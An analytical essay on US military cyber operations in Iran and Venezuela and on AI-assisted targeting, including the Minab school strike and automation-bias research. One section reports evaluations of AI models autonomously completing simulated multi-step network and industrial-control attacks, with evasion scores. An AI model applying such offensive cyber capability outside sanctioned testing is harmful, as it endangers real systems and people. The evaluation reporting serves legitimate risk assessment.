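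On the night of 21–22 June 2025, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in Operation Midnight Hammer. The Pentagon immediately acknowledged that Cyber Command had supported the strikes but gave few details, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command supports strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities* (2025).

The Record published the fuller account in February 2026, in *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes*. Several unnamed US officials said that operators using NSA intelligence had attacked a separate military system connected to the sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan, and that this helped prevent Iran from launching missiles at the American aircraft. Breaking into the systems at the fortified sites would have been harder.

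The operation suited the use of cyber, because the aircraft hit all three sites in less than half an hour, so a short disruption would have been enough. It followed more than a week of Israeli air attacks, and the United States used stealth bombers. RUSI's *Control, Alt, Influence* notes that American and Israeli efforts had severely degraded Iran's air defences in 2024 and 2025, and describes the cyber contribution as alleged.

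Official statements establish that Cyber Command took part, but the claim that it silenced air defences comes from anonymous officials. Even if they are right about the intrusion, it is unclear how much it contributed to the absence of Iranian missile launches, because some batteries may already have been damaged and others may never have detected the bombers.

### What turned off the lights in Caracas

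On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Donald Trump said most of the city's lights had gone out because of "a certain expertise that we have". He later credited a "discombobulator". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Cyber Command and Space Command had used layered effects to "create a pathway" for the force.

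Unnamed officials told The Record that cyber operations had cut the power and disrupted air defence radars and handheld radios. Former officials and experts quoted in Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) also thought the power cut looked like a military cyber operation.

Much of the public evidence points to physical damage. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos and photographs of at least three damaged substations, with wrecked equipment, leaking oil and what appear to be bullet holes. Electricity and military experts who reviewed the material said this damage alone could explain the outages. Airwars (2026) lists exact locations for two of the substations. Venezuela's state electricity company said the attack had severely damaged both and put four transmission lines out of service.

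The length of the outages also fits physical damage, because engineers can often reverse a purely digital interruption within minutes but need longer to work around broken equipment. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer and digital rights advocate, told CyberScoop that affected areas had no power for a couple of hours and that her team in Venezuela had seen no widespread blackout.

None of this rules out a cyberattack. Earl Shockley, a former grid engineer, suggested that operators could have shut off the power first and that gunfire and missiles could then have delayed repairs. Comparing the minute each line failed with the minute each substation came under fire would help test this explanation. By early February, neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had publicly confirmed that a cyberattack caused the outage.

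RUSI adds that Venezuela's grid was failing long before the raid. The country gets roughly 70% to 80% of its electricity from a single dam, and most experts blamed a huge blackout in 2019 on decaying infrastructure, although Maduro accused the United States of sabotage. A neglected grid may be easier to break into, but the effects of an attack are harder to contain and to tell apart from an ordinary failure. RUSI also argues that once a military operation is under way, bombing infrastructure offers more certainty than a cyberattack. Even if hackers caused the blackout, the raid depended on disabling air defences, which jamming or bombs could have done without cutting the power.

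Cyber espionage may have mattered more. In September 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that cyber operations had built the "flawless intelligence picture" that let special forces find Maduro. He said they apprehended Maduro within four minutes of landing (Matishak, 2026, *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro*). Ellis was praising his own agency and released no evidence, but his claim is plausible because RUSI judged in January that the United States almost certainly had access to Venezuelan networks for intelligence.

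American officials now have reasons to publicize operations that they would once have kept secret. Lawfare reports that the national cyber strategy published in March 2026 credits cyber operations with leaving adversaries "blind and uncomprehending" during Maduro's capture. Public claims may deter opponents and attract recruits. At a Senate hearing on the operations, Senator Mike Rounds mentioned recruitment as a reason to disclose more.

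Erica Lonergan, a scholar of cyber conflict, told The Record that Iran and Venezuela suggest the "ideal use cases" for cyber operations in support of conventional forces. She welcomes the fact that such operations are becoming routine, because it moves military thinking away from treating cyber as a unique and dangerous capability. But she would not use the two cases to predict what would happen against China. In both, the United States chose the moment and needed to disrupt a much weaker opponent only briefly. Rudd describes China's cyber force as substantial and says its hackers are already trying to enter American infrastructure to prepare for a crisis.

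### Who authorises a cyber effect

An officer asked to approve a strike on the truck usually has a particular target, a weapon and an estimate of who might be hurt. For a cyber effect, people make several of the important decisions much earlier. Someone has to authorise the intrusion that gains access, perhaps a year before anyone plans a strike, and decide whether to keep the access for espionage or reserve it for an attack.

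In the United States, senior government officials have traditionally held this authority. A 2018 presidential memorandum replaced a slower multi-agency review and allowed the president to delegate more decisions to the defence secretary. Rudd says the 2026 strategy gives cyber forces more latitude. Neither change lets a targeting cell order a new intrusion as it would order an air strike.

Planners can put a cyber annex in each phase of an operations plan, a former operator told Breaking Defense. The senior officials who approve the plan can then authorize the cyber effects in advance and let a commander decide when to trigger them. Since the second half of 2025, the Pentagon's Joint Staff has developed a cell to coordinate cyber and other non-kinetic effects with planned operations worldwide, according to The Record. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of Cyber Command,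 said that the military now treated cyber like a physical weapon and no longer as an add-on.

A separate review makes sense because an attack may deprive an intelligence agency of a source it has spent years developing. Rudd runs both Cyber Command and the NSA, so he can quickly settle conflicts between attacking and protecting a source, but this leaves one person to weigh the interests of both organisations. Effects can also cross borders, as they did with the German wind turbines, so the decision concerns diplomats as well as commanders.

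Civilian harm is also harder to estimate. A weaponeer can draw a blast radius around the truck, but has no equivalent way to see which hospitals, water pumps and traffic lights depend on a power network. RUSI cites reports linking 26 deaths to Venezuela's 2019 blackout. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution still apply to a cyberattack that cuts off a city's power, so the person approving it has to rely on engineers' forecasts of how the network will fail. An approval given weeks ahead also needs to be rechecked, because a hospital may have lost its backup generator since.

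### Whether AI shortens the preparation

Ellis says that AI brings "speed and scale" to CIA cyber operations, and Rudd says that many of Cyber Command's AI pilot projects are having operational effects, but neither says how much time AI saves.

Criminal hackers have become faster, though not only because of AI. Uren cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that intruders took an average of about half an hour to move from their entry point to another part of the victim's network, down from almost 100 minutes in 2021. Those victims are mostly ordinary organisations, and the times don't include the initial break-in.

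In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated from its tests that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The first rate would multiply task length by about 2.8 in a year, and the second by about 5.9. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

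AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a planned sequence of weaknesses. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the results from spring 2026. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

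The model completed all 32 steps without a person's help in six of ten attempts, which is a considerable achievement. If the steps were equally difficult and independent, a 60% success rate would mean that the model succeeded at each step about 98.4% of the time. But ten attempts are few, and six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

The ranges also leave out much of what makes a military network hard to attack. The model starts with access to the network, which can take months to gain. AISI says the ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that the model is not penalized for setting off alerts. If a defender had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps, the intruder would go undetected throughout only 19% of the time, which would cut a 60% success rate to about 12%.

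AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. In a strike, a cyber operation must also take effect at the right minute and last long enough, and a failed attempt may alert the defender and rule out further attempts.

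Newer models have improved unevenly. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's September 2026 model succeeded in all of the company's short network attack tests, up from 94% for an earlier model. It scored 52% on evasion tests, against 51% for the earlier model. Evasion matters particularly to armed forces, which may need to keep their access to a system hidden for months. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

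AI will probably shorten some parts of the preparation more than others. If a six-month effort were split equally between studying software and gaining a secure foothold, making the study ten times faster would cut the total to 3.3 months. Faster study would not help operators obtain a rare military system to practise on, or predict how its crew will react when the screen freezes.

Defenders can also use AI to find intruders and weaknesses, and Rudd says Cyber Command is investing in it for that purpose. If better defences raised the monthly chance of losing access to a network from 5% to 15%, the chance of keeping that access for a year would fall from 54% to 14%. Operators might then have to gain access much closer to the strike, although they might also need less time to do so.

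## The war with Iran in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. The American part of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, is the most complete publicly known case so far of cyber operations, sensor fusion, targeting software and precision weapons being used in one sequence. Named officials have described that sequence only in general terms. Most of the detail comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and analysts have inferred some of the rest.

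### The opening hours

General Dan Caine told reporters on 2 March that Cyber Command and Space Command were among the "first movers" in the attack. According to Matishak's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*, Caine said they had disrupted communications and sensor networks and left Iran unable to see, coordinate or respond effectively. He did not identify any of the networks, and Defense One's *Cyber, Space Commands were among 'first movers' in strikes on Iran* noted the lack of detail.

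What the space units did can only be inferred. Charles Galbreath, a space analyst at the Mitchell Institute, suggests in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Space Command Among 'First Movers' in Strikes Against Iran* that they may have jammed Iran's satellite communications and navigation while protecting American GPS signals. That would be electronic warfare, although Caine grouped it with cyber operations as "non-kinetic effects".

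The opening attack did not stop Iran from retaliating. An Army report describes Iran's strikes on American bases in the first hours as the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Disrupted networks may still have made the response smaller or less accurate. But bases don't move, so a missile crew with stored coordinates and standing orders could fire at one without a working radar picture.

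Israel's search for Khamenei had reportedly begun years earlier. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Israel had been hacking nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years and sending the encrypted images to servers in Israel, according to The News (2026). Iran probably used the same cameras to find protesters, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*.

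Israeli agents used the footage to compile files on the schedules of officials' bodyguards and drivers, according to The Jewish Chronicle. Guards and drivers are easier to follow than the officials because they park on the same streets day after day. If several officials' drivers arrive at one compound on a Saturday morning, an analyst can infer a meeting without seeing the officials themselves.

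Israel also had intercepted communications and informants, according to The Free Press Journal's *Israel Used Hacked Traffic Cameras, Mobile Networks To Track Khamenei*. Analysts used social network analysis, which maps who is in contact with whom, to find the people and places at the centre of Iran's leadership. On the morning of the strike, Israel reportedly used hacked cameras and mobile networks for a last check on Khamenei. According to The Jewish Chronicle, Israel also disrupted parts of several phone towers near his compound so that anyone calling to warn his guards would get a busy signal.

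NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* separately cites an anonymous senior Israeli defence official as saying that the cameras helped Israeli warplanes locate Khamenei. NPR had not confirmed the Financial Times' report that Israel combined the footage with billions of data points to build a bank of targets. The official also said that Israeli generals moved their cars from their usual parking spots to deceive Iran before the attack, and that American warplanes stood in southern Israel as a distraction while Israel prepared to launch its own jets from a base in the north.

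The camera story is plausible, but officials have a motive to tell it, because crediting cameras helps protect informants. On the other hand, talking about the cameras would end any access Israel still had to them. AI's role is less certain than the hacking. Omer Benjakob, a cybersecurity reporter at the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, told NPR that Israel "used, or very likely used" advanced data fusion that a layperson would call AI.

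CENTCOM used the Maven Smart System (MSS) for the American targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, has said publicly that his command used AI. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, gives the best account of how, based on unnamed officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry. The officials said staff had to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. Staff entered potential targets into MSS, and a list of recommended targets for the first day emerged. Analysts, lawyers, commanders and launch crews traditionally also take part, but the officials did not say how long each spent on a target.

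The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, describes Anthropic's Claude as an additional "reasoning layer" within MSS during the campaign. CSIS cites press reports for its statement that Claude was used in the war. Neither source establishes what Claude contributed to any particular target.

The strikes hit command centres, missile sites and the compound where Khamenei was meeting his advisers. Cooper later said that the United States had achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days. CENTCOM reported that Iranian missile and drone launches had fallen by more than 90% by late March. As with the Scuds in 1991, the drop in launches does not show how many launchers the attackers destroyed. By November President Trump was considering new strikes to stop Iran from rebuilding its missile and nuclear programmes, according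 to a Russian summary of reporting by The Atlantic, so at least some of the damage was temporary.

### What the numbers measure

| Claim | Who made it | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours | Pentagon leaders | About 42 an hour |
| More than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | CENTCOM | About 340 a day |
| Ten times what was possible before MSS | CSIS | About 100 targets in 24 hours before MSS |
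| Some processes cut from hours or days to seconds | Cooper | Unknown, because he did not give times for each step |
| Threat warnings reach cockpits in 2–3 seconds, down from 20–30 minutes | Lieutenant General Michael Conley, Air Force Special Operations Command | About 600 times faster |
| Much of the work on target lists cut from hours to several minutes | Unnamed officials in the Pentagon inquiry | Perhaps 20 to 100 times faster |

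The claims about speed concern particular tasks. Conley's figure, which Brennan reports, is the most precise, but it describes how quickly aircrews learn of a threat to themselves. A faster warning can save a crew's life without shortening the time needed to find and approve a target. Cooper's "seconds" can't describe a whole kill chain either, since a cruise missile's flight alone may take an hour or more.

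The target counts are hard to interpret because planners could list a naval base as one target or list its buildings as 40. The United States has not published how many of the 13,000 targets were already on a list when the war began. If CENTCOM could process only 100 new targets a day, as CSIS's comparison implies for the years before MSS, it would have processed 3,800 in 38 days. The other 9,200 could then have come from a list prepared in peacetime.

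The number of rejected recommendations is also unknown. The published total for the first day would be the same whether people rejected 4,000 of 5,000 proposed targets or ten of 1,010. The first case would mean that the review screened out most proposals, while the second would mean that either the proposals were excellent or hardly anyone was checking them.

A strike can also hit the wrong target, because the missile misses, hits a decoy or destroys a building that was listed in error. If 1% of the 13,000 targets were based on entries that were out of date in a way that mattered, the campaign would have hit 130 wrong places. Nobody has published an error rate. The Pentagon reported on the war mainly through target counts, and Caine and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stopped holding press conferences after the beginning of May, according to the summary of The Atlantic's reporting.

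### The drone that reached Port Shuaiba

Iran put together its own kill chain with much simpler equipment. On 1 March one of its drones flew through the roof of an American operations centre at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait, killing six soldiers and wounding 35.

The Army had moved the unit there from a nearby base to spread out its forces, and judged that a working commercial port would deter an Iranian attack. Soldiers told CBS News that, according to American intelligence, the site was already on an Iranian target list. AP's *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* reports sworn statements from several soldiers that small quadcopter drones had hovered over the port the night before, apparently watching how the troops reacted to alarms. It remains unconfirmed who flew them.

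The defenders' kill chain failed at the first step, detection. Soldiers had been in bunkers since 7 a.m. when a loudspeaker announced an "all clear" at about 9.38. They took off their helmets and went back to work, and the drone struck about 20 minutes later. Radar never detected it and no alarm sounded, according to AP's *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The nearest air defence was a Patriot battery more than ten miles away, which was poorly suited to shooting down drones. One soldier said the Army had called a counter-drone system "not a priority" for the site.

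The Army concluded that it had made every effort to prevent the deaths. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with soldiers' statements in the same report that their requests for a counter-drone system and overhead cover were refused. Conley's two-second warnings could not have helped at Port Shuaiba, because there was no detection to pass on.

A drone can hit a fixed building by flying to stored coordinates, without recognising anything, so the attack is not evidence that Iranian drones selected their own targets. On the American side, Brennan writes that Lattice, software made by the defence company Anduril, fused sensor data to support "autonomous operations". That phrase can cover navigation or sensor control as well as attacks, so it does not establish that an American weapon chose its own target. Public evidence that any weapon in this war did so is much weaker than in the Zaporizhzhia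 case in Ukraine.

### Iran's attacks on the sensors and links

Iran also attacked the equipment that American forces use to find targets and direct aircraft. Scanlon (2026) reports that by 1 April Iran had hit radars, satellite communications and important aircraft at at least seven American bases in Bahrain, Qatar, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Some of the radars were used for missile defence.

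The attacks began on the first day, when a drone struck the US naval base in Bahrain. On 13 March an attack damaged five KC-135 tankers on the ground at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, according to two US officials. Two weeks later, missiles and drones hit the same base and damaged an E-3 Sentry, a radar aircraft that tracks other aircraft over a wide area and directs friendly ones.

Each kind of loss affects a different part of the chain. Without a radar, commanders may not find an incoming drone in time. A headquarters that loses its satellite terminal may have a good track but be unable to send it to anyone. Fighters that can't refuel from a tanker spend less time over Iran waiting for a target to appear.

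Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told Scanlon that the pattern pointed to deliberate doctrine, "or something close enough to it". Iranian launches had fallen sharply by then, and the remaining ones concentrated on radars, satellite terminals, tankers and finally the E-3. An enemy with few missiles left would sensibly use them on such equipment. Joe Costa, a former Pentagon planning official now at the Atlantic Council, gave the simpler explanation that stationary equipment on the ground is much easier to hit than aircraft in flight. The two explanations are compatible.

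The damage did not stop the American campaign. Costa noted that the United States can quickly bring in replacements from elsewhere, though doing so increasingly reduces its readiness for other conflicts. The Congressional Budget Office put American equipment losses at $1.9 billion, according to the summary of The Atlantic's reporting. A kill web with spare sensors and aircraft can keep working after such losses until the spares run out. The American force also had other bases, other tankers and control of the air.

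### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. There is no final death toll. In its investigation, Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and called the strike the American targeting error that has killed the most children this century. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and other reports put the toll above 170.

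President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had found the United States responsible, citing officials and others familiar with its preliminary findings. Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon personnel had known within hours of the strike. The government has still not publicly accepted responsibility.

The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base. Commercial satellite images show that by about 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

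The main record was not updated. Officials told The New York Times, according to The Jerusalem Post, that CENTCOM built its target coordinates on Defense Intelligence Agency information that still labelled the school a military target. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites another New York Times report that staff relied on satellite images about seven years old, in which the school did not appear. Images that old would date from early 2019, when the walls and the pitch were already there. Either the images were somewhat older than reported, or they showed the changes and nobody recognised a school.

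Staff then had little time to find the mistake, because the administration wanted an overwhelming first strike and shortened the period for settling the target list. Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm prevention teams by roughly 90%, and CENTCOM's own team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not required, but they had become routine in the preceding years.

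There may also have been direct warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Rechecking might not have taken long. If, hypothetically, alerts covered 300 of the first 1,000 targets and each recheck took two hours, 25 analysts working eight hours a day would have finished in three days.

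In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the missiles' intended point of impact and that they had not strayed from the neighbouring base. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and at Lamerd, where weapons scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes. The Lamerd attack killed 22 civilians, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). CENTCOM denies responsibility for Lamerd, and the White House and the State Department rejected the whole report.

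"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require, and the mission's findings are not binding, but its argument that the United States failed to do everything feasible to verify the target is strong. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in March from the reports about old data. Planners had chosen the site before the war began, so it was feasible to check a commercial satellite image, and the markings on the playground had been visible for years.

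### Whether AI contributed to the deaths at Minab

The school's wrong label was in the database years before the war, which fits Albergotti's finding that people compiled the lists of fixed targets. No public evidence shows that an image-recognition program mistook the school for a military building, or that Claude or another language model recommended it as a target.

However, MSS did quickly carry the wrong label from a database to a strike list. Staff entered the site with its old classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Bloomberg's sources do not say whether an algorithm ranked it highly or a person chose it because the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a priority.

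Officials in the Pentagon inquiry claim that some CENTCOM staff relied too much on MSS and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its deficiencies, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. People familiar with the company's contracts agree that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but say that users often form their own idea of what such tools do.

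CNN's sources seem to contradict this account, because staff who were waiting for the software to warn them should have noticed the alerts. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in a different program from the one the strike planners used, or if so many targets carried alerts that people stopped treating them as a reason to delay. The full investigation should be able to settle this from the system's logs.

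After the strike, Palantir added functions to MSS that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. They might well have caught the Minab error if they could read the analyst's 2019 note or compare the old record with a recent image. The anomalies found so far also suggest that other entries besides the school's were wrong.

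Outsiders can't test most of these claims, because the Pentagon has not released its report. Investigators submitted it in April, according to Egypt Independent, and members of Congress demanded the findings in July. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the investigators' report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had not explained the strike. The allegation of overreliance on AI, made by people who worked on the inquiry, is therefore credible but unproven.

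### What produced the tempo

CSIS and Brennan both treat the campaign as a demonstration of what AI can add to targeting. The strongest evidence is the reported reduction of target-list work from hours to minutes, partly because the officials who reported it were explaining a disaster and had no product to promote. A staff that needs only minutes for each list, instead of several hours, can redo it whenever an aircraft breaks down or a new report comes in, rather than once or twice a day.

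Other advantages could have produced much of this tempo. Earlier attacks had already weakened Iran's air defences, so aircraft could return day after day with less risk. The United States had enough missiles and bombs within reach for thousands of strikes. Israel had reportedly watched Tehran through its traffic cameras for years, and American databases already listed sites such as the one in Minab. None of these advantages depended on MSS, and without them, listing targets faster would only have added to the backlog of targets not yet struck.

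The pace of the campaign helps a little to separate the two explanations. If 1,000 of the 13,000 targets were hit on the first day, the average over the remaining 37 days was about 324 a day, less than a third of the opening rate. CENTCOM had the same software throughout, so the drop suggests that something else limited the pace after the first day, such as the supply of prepared targets, the number of aircraft and weapons available, or a decision to slow down. It also suggests that preparation before the war contributed a lot to the first-day total.

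MSS may have reduced the staff needed for targeting more than it increased the number of strikes. The hundredfold cut in staff reported from the Scarlet Dragon exercises implies that an army willing to use thousands of people could sustain a high pace without the software. CSIS's tenfold figure would be better evidence of a higher maximum pace if it came with an explanation of how the previous maximum was measured.

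Software probably mattered most for targets that moved. Fusing reports within seconds might make it possible to find mobile launchers in time to strike them, which most aircrews failed to do in the Scud hunt of 1991. Outsiders can't test this unless the Pentagon publishes how many mobile launchers it found during the war, how long each strike took from detection to impact and how many of the launchers were real. The total of 13,000 combines those cases with buildings that had stood in the same place for decades. Integration very likely made the campaign faster and reduced the staff it needed, but on the public evidence air superiority, munitions and years of intelligence explain more of its scale.

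## Whether human approval still works as a check

An officer's approval works as a check on a kill chain only if the officer is likely to refuse a wrong target. The officer needs time to examine the case and some information from outside the software that proposed the target. The officer must also know enough to recognise a mistake and be free to refuse without proving the software wrong. Mistakes must have consequences, so that the people who can correct the cause learn of them and have a reason to act. An approval that lacks several of these conditions can leave the same record as one that meets them all.

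### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot air defence system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and classifies them automatically. On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading towards them. The crew queried the aircraft's transponder, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen. In a second incident during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The battery shot it down and killed the pilot.

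The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). If they had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered how to recognise threats in general and gave little attention to false alarms.

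The battery crew also had almost no independent information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Coalition aircraft used both encrypted and unencrypted transponder codes. Nobody had loaded the unencrypted codes into the battery's equipment, and the Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault that the aircraft's crew did not know about. The battery crew therefore had only the radar track and the lack of a transponder reply as evidence.

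An aircraft's failure to answer an identification signal was poor evidence that it was an enemy. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. At a hypothetical transponder failure rate of 5%, about 2,050 friendly flights would have gone unidentified by the system, more than 200 for every missile engaged.

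Because of the same imbalance, rare errors made up a large share of Patriot engagements. American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties. But they engaged only 11 targets in the whole campaign, so those two aircraft made up 18% of their engagements.

Hawley (2007), who assessed the shootings for the Army, traces them in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* to choices designers, trainers and commanders made over many years. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but developers did not fully correct the problem and the crews' training did not cover it. An Army board of inquiry criticised that training as "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley warns against putting too much blame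 on operators who largely did what the Army had taught them.

Other research also looks beyond the operator. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, attributes overreliance on automation to users, technical design and organisations. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that accidents become more likely when developers hear from military operators only in final testing, too late to change the basic design.

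A general instruction to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped on the Vincennes, where officers believed spoken reports over a correct altitude reading. The Washington Institute argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. To do that, a Patriot crew would have needed to know that a friendly aircraft descending with a broken transponder could look like a missile.

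### What experiments have measured

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape, and practised on five pictures with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features partly or wholly hidden.

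After most answers, an adviser recommended an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its advice was correct.

Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answer 23% of the time. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answer an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that greater knowledge corrects this.

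The pattern is plausible, but these rates do not measure mistakes, because some of the advice was correct. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so following an adviser may have been sensible. The estimate for the best-informed people is less certain than the others because only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

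*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 run of the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were aged 25 or under. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the other group.

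Those percentages also include trials in which the AI's advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores and background in AI. Participants made these errors even though the correct answer was visible.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public did so in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate distrust of AI. The paper says it kept only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but it counts 516 trials for the cadets, close to the 524 expected if every easier round with AI advice were included. If all those rounds were included, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

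The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is more solid, but its cause is uncertain. Cadets got 77% correct in practice, against 52% for the public. They still followed wrong advice less often after adjustment for practice scores, so skill at recognising aircraft does not fully explain the difference. Military training might explain the rest, but so might the academy's selection of students or the three years between the two surveys. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

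Neither experiment closely resembles a targeting cell. The adviser was wrong in about half the trials, which gave people good reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has checked 200 good recommendations in a row may check the next one less carefully, so more accurate software could weaken human review. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short to show how people perform at the end of a night shift.

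The adviser in these experiments only recommended an identification. A language model can add a page of reasons, and the results do not show whether those reasons would help officers judge the recommendation or merely persuade them to accept it. The experiments also left out cases in which software misses a target or a danger and nobody notices because it gave no alert.

In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high. A reviewer can therefore be too sceptical of software in general and still fail to check its high-confidence predictions.

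### Eighty-six seconds for each target

American forces reportedly struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If one officer had to approve that many in 24 hours, each would get about 86 seconds. Ten teams working in parallel would have about 14 minutes per target, but only if the targets arrived evenly.

| Hypothetical arrangement for 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Time for each target |
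|---|---|
| One approver | 86 seconds |
| Ten teams, targets arriving evenly | 14 minutes |
| Ten teams, during a rush in which a third of the targets arrive in two hours | 3.6 minutes |
| Ten teams, with 900 targets reviewed before the war | 2 hours 24 minutes for each of the other 100 |

Keeping ten teams on duty around the clock would take 30 teams working eight-hour shifts. If one commander still had to sign every strike, the teams could prepare the cases better, but the commander would have at most 86 seconds for each.

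Reviewing targets before a war gives officers far more time for each one than adding staff on the day. A single team reviewing 900 targets over 90 days would handle ten a day, with 48 minutes for each in an eight-hour shift. On the first day of the war, all ten teams could then concentrate on the 100 new targets. For a target already reviewed, 86 seconds might be enough for the last check if the officer has a recent image to compare and only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It would not be enough to establish for the first time that a building is a missile depot.

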